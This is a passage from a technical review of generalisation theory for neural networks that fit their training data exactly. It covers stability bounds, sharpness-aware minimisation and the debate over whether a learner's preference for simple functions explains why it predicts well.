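Deep networks raise a further difficulty for stability arguments because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. A large change in the weights need not change the predictions much, so El Harzli and colleagues compare predictions directly. They study ReLU networks without bias terms that fit labels of 1 and −1 exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. They call such a network stable if replacing one training example probably changes the prediction at a random new input by at most ε, where ε shrinks as a power of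 n.

Their main theorem requires a stable early part followed by a layer k whose weight matrix is close to rank one. A rank-one layer passes on a single number. The later layers can only multiply that number by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. The minimum-norm condition keeps the number away from zero, because later layers would need large weights to turn a tiny number into a label of 1 or −1. A small change in the early layers therefore causes only a small change in the output.

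The small change can still grow considerably on the way. For a network with L layers, the theorem multiplies the instability of the early part by a constant times

1 + B^(2L−k+1) + aB^(3L−k+1)

where a measures how far layer k is from rank one and B limits the size of the weights in some network that fits the data. With L = 5, k = 2 and B = 2, the middle term is already 512. If layer k is not close to rank one, stability can fail altogether. El Harzli and colleagues constructed a case in which the early part is stable but replacing one example changes the final prediction by more than a fixed constant.

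The theorem shows how stability can propagate through a network, but it does not explain what produces the stability. Keeping B fixed as n grows also limits the label noise the theorem can cover.

Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, obtain a more explicit rate for networks with one wide hidden layer. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, chosen to increase the loss, in order to find solutions where the loss stays low nearby. Let g(ε) be the distance that the weights must move from their starting point to reach a training loss of ε. After T steps, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most of order

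g(1/T)²/n + 1/T

If the network's initial features separate the two classes by a fixed margin, g(ε) grows only like log(1/ε). With T proportional to n, the gap is then about 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem does little to explain the particular benefits of sharpness-aware training, because it applies only to shifts of order 1/T² or smaller, including the zero shift of ordinary gradient descent.

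The margin condition excludes label noise, and some condition like it is unavoidable. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if even the best classifier errs at a rate q, an interpolating classifier has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data there is.

### Whether simplicity explains good prediction

Many accounts of exact fitting rely on the claims that the learning method picks the simplest function that fits the data, for instance the one with the smallest norm, and that simple functions predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves the main step unexplained.

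In classical theory, a class of functions is simple if it has limited flexibility, and theorems such as those on VC dimension connect this kind of simplicity to prediction. A class containing only a few functions is simple in this sense, however complicated those functions are. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but they form a class with infinite VC dimension. The newer accounts call an individual function simple if it has a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that kind of simplicity, and they think that calling such a function simple makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

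They also point out that the simplicity of an individual function depends on how we describe it. To see this for the norm, suppose a regression has a single training example with two features, both equal to 1, and the label 1. The minimum-norm solution gives each feature a weight of ½. If we measure the second feature in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 10, and it contributes 99% of the minimum-norm solution's prediction. The available functions are the same, but a different one now has the smallest norm.

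Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simple functions, but endorse none of them. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is that the way people collect and organise data may create simple patterns. They also discuss proposals for single domains, such as the argument that photographs have particular statistical regularities which deep networks can exploit.

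The best reply from the other side is in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, which relies on a theorem about individual functions, a relative of the earlier compression bound that also allows training errors. Before seeing the data, give every function h in a countable list a prior probability P(h). For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h on the list satisfies

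test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The bound holds even if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be looser. If the prior gives shorter descriptions higher probability, the compressed file size of a trained network gives an upper bound on its error. The paper cites a network with millions of parameters for which this bound on CIFAR-10 error is 16.6%, with 95% confidence. No short description fits random labels, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee for them.

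The paper also uses a polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on higher powers, to illustrate how a flexible model can favour simple fits. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise. On this view, a large model doesn't need a hard limit on its flexibility as long as it favours some of the functions that fit the data over others.

This reply shows that a property of a single function can guarantee good prediction, but the proof of the theorem also supports part of the criticism. Like the proof of the compression bound, it adds up a small probability of failure, P(h)δ, for every function on the list. It does not use the fact that the favoured functions are short or smooth. An arbitrary list of complicated functions would get the same guarantee if we gave them high probabilities in advance. Favouring short descriptions helps only because some of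 them turn out to fit real data. We can check this for each trained network, so the guarantee does not rest on an assumption, but the theorem does not explain why this is true of photographs.

The reply is even weaker for predictors that fit noisy labels exactly, because the description has to include the wrong labels. This requirement kept the earlier compression bound for MNIST near 39%.

The norm bound of Koehler and colleagues applies to interpolants of noisy data, which makes it an exception to the claim by Sterkenburg and colleagues that norm-based bounds are typically useless for exact fits. But its benign case also requires ‖w*‖²T/n to be small, so the true function must have a small norm, measured in the same units as the learned one. In the two-feature example, choosing smaller units for the second feature helps if the label depends on that feature and hurts if it depends on the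 other.
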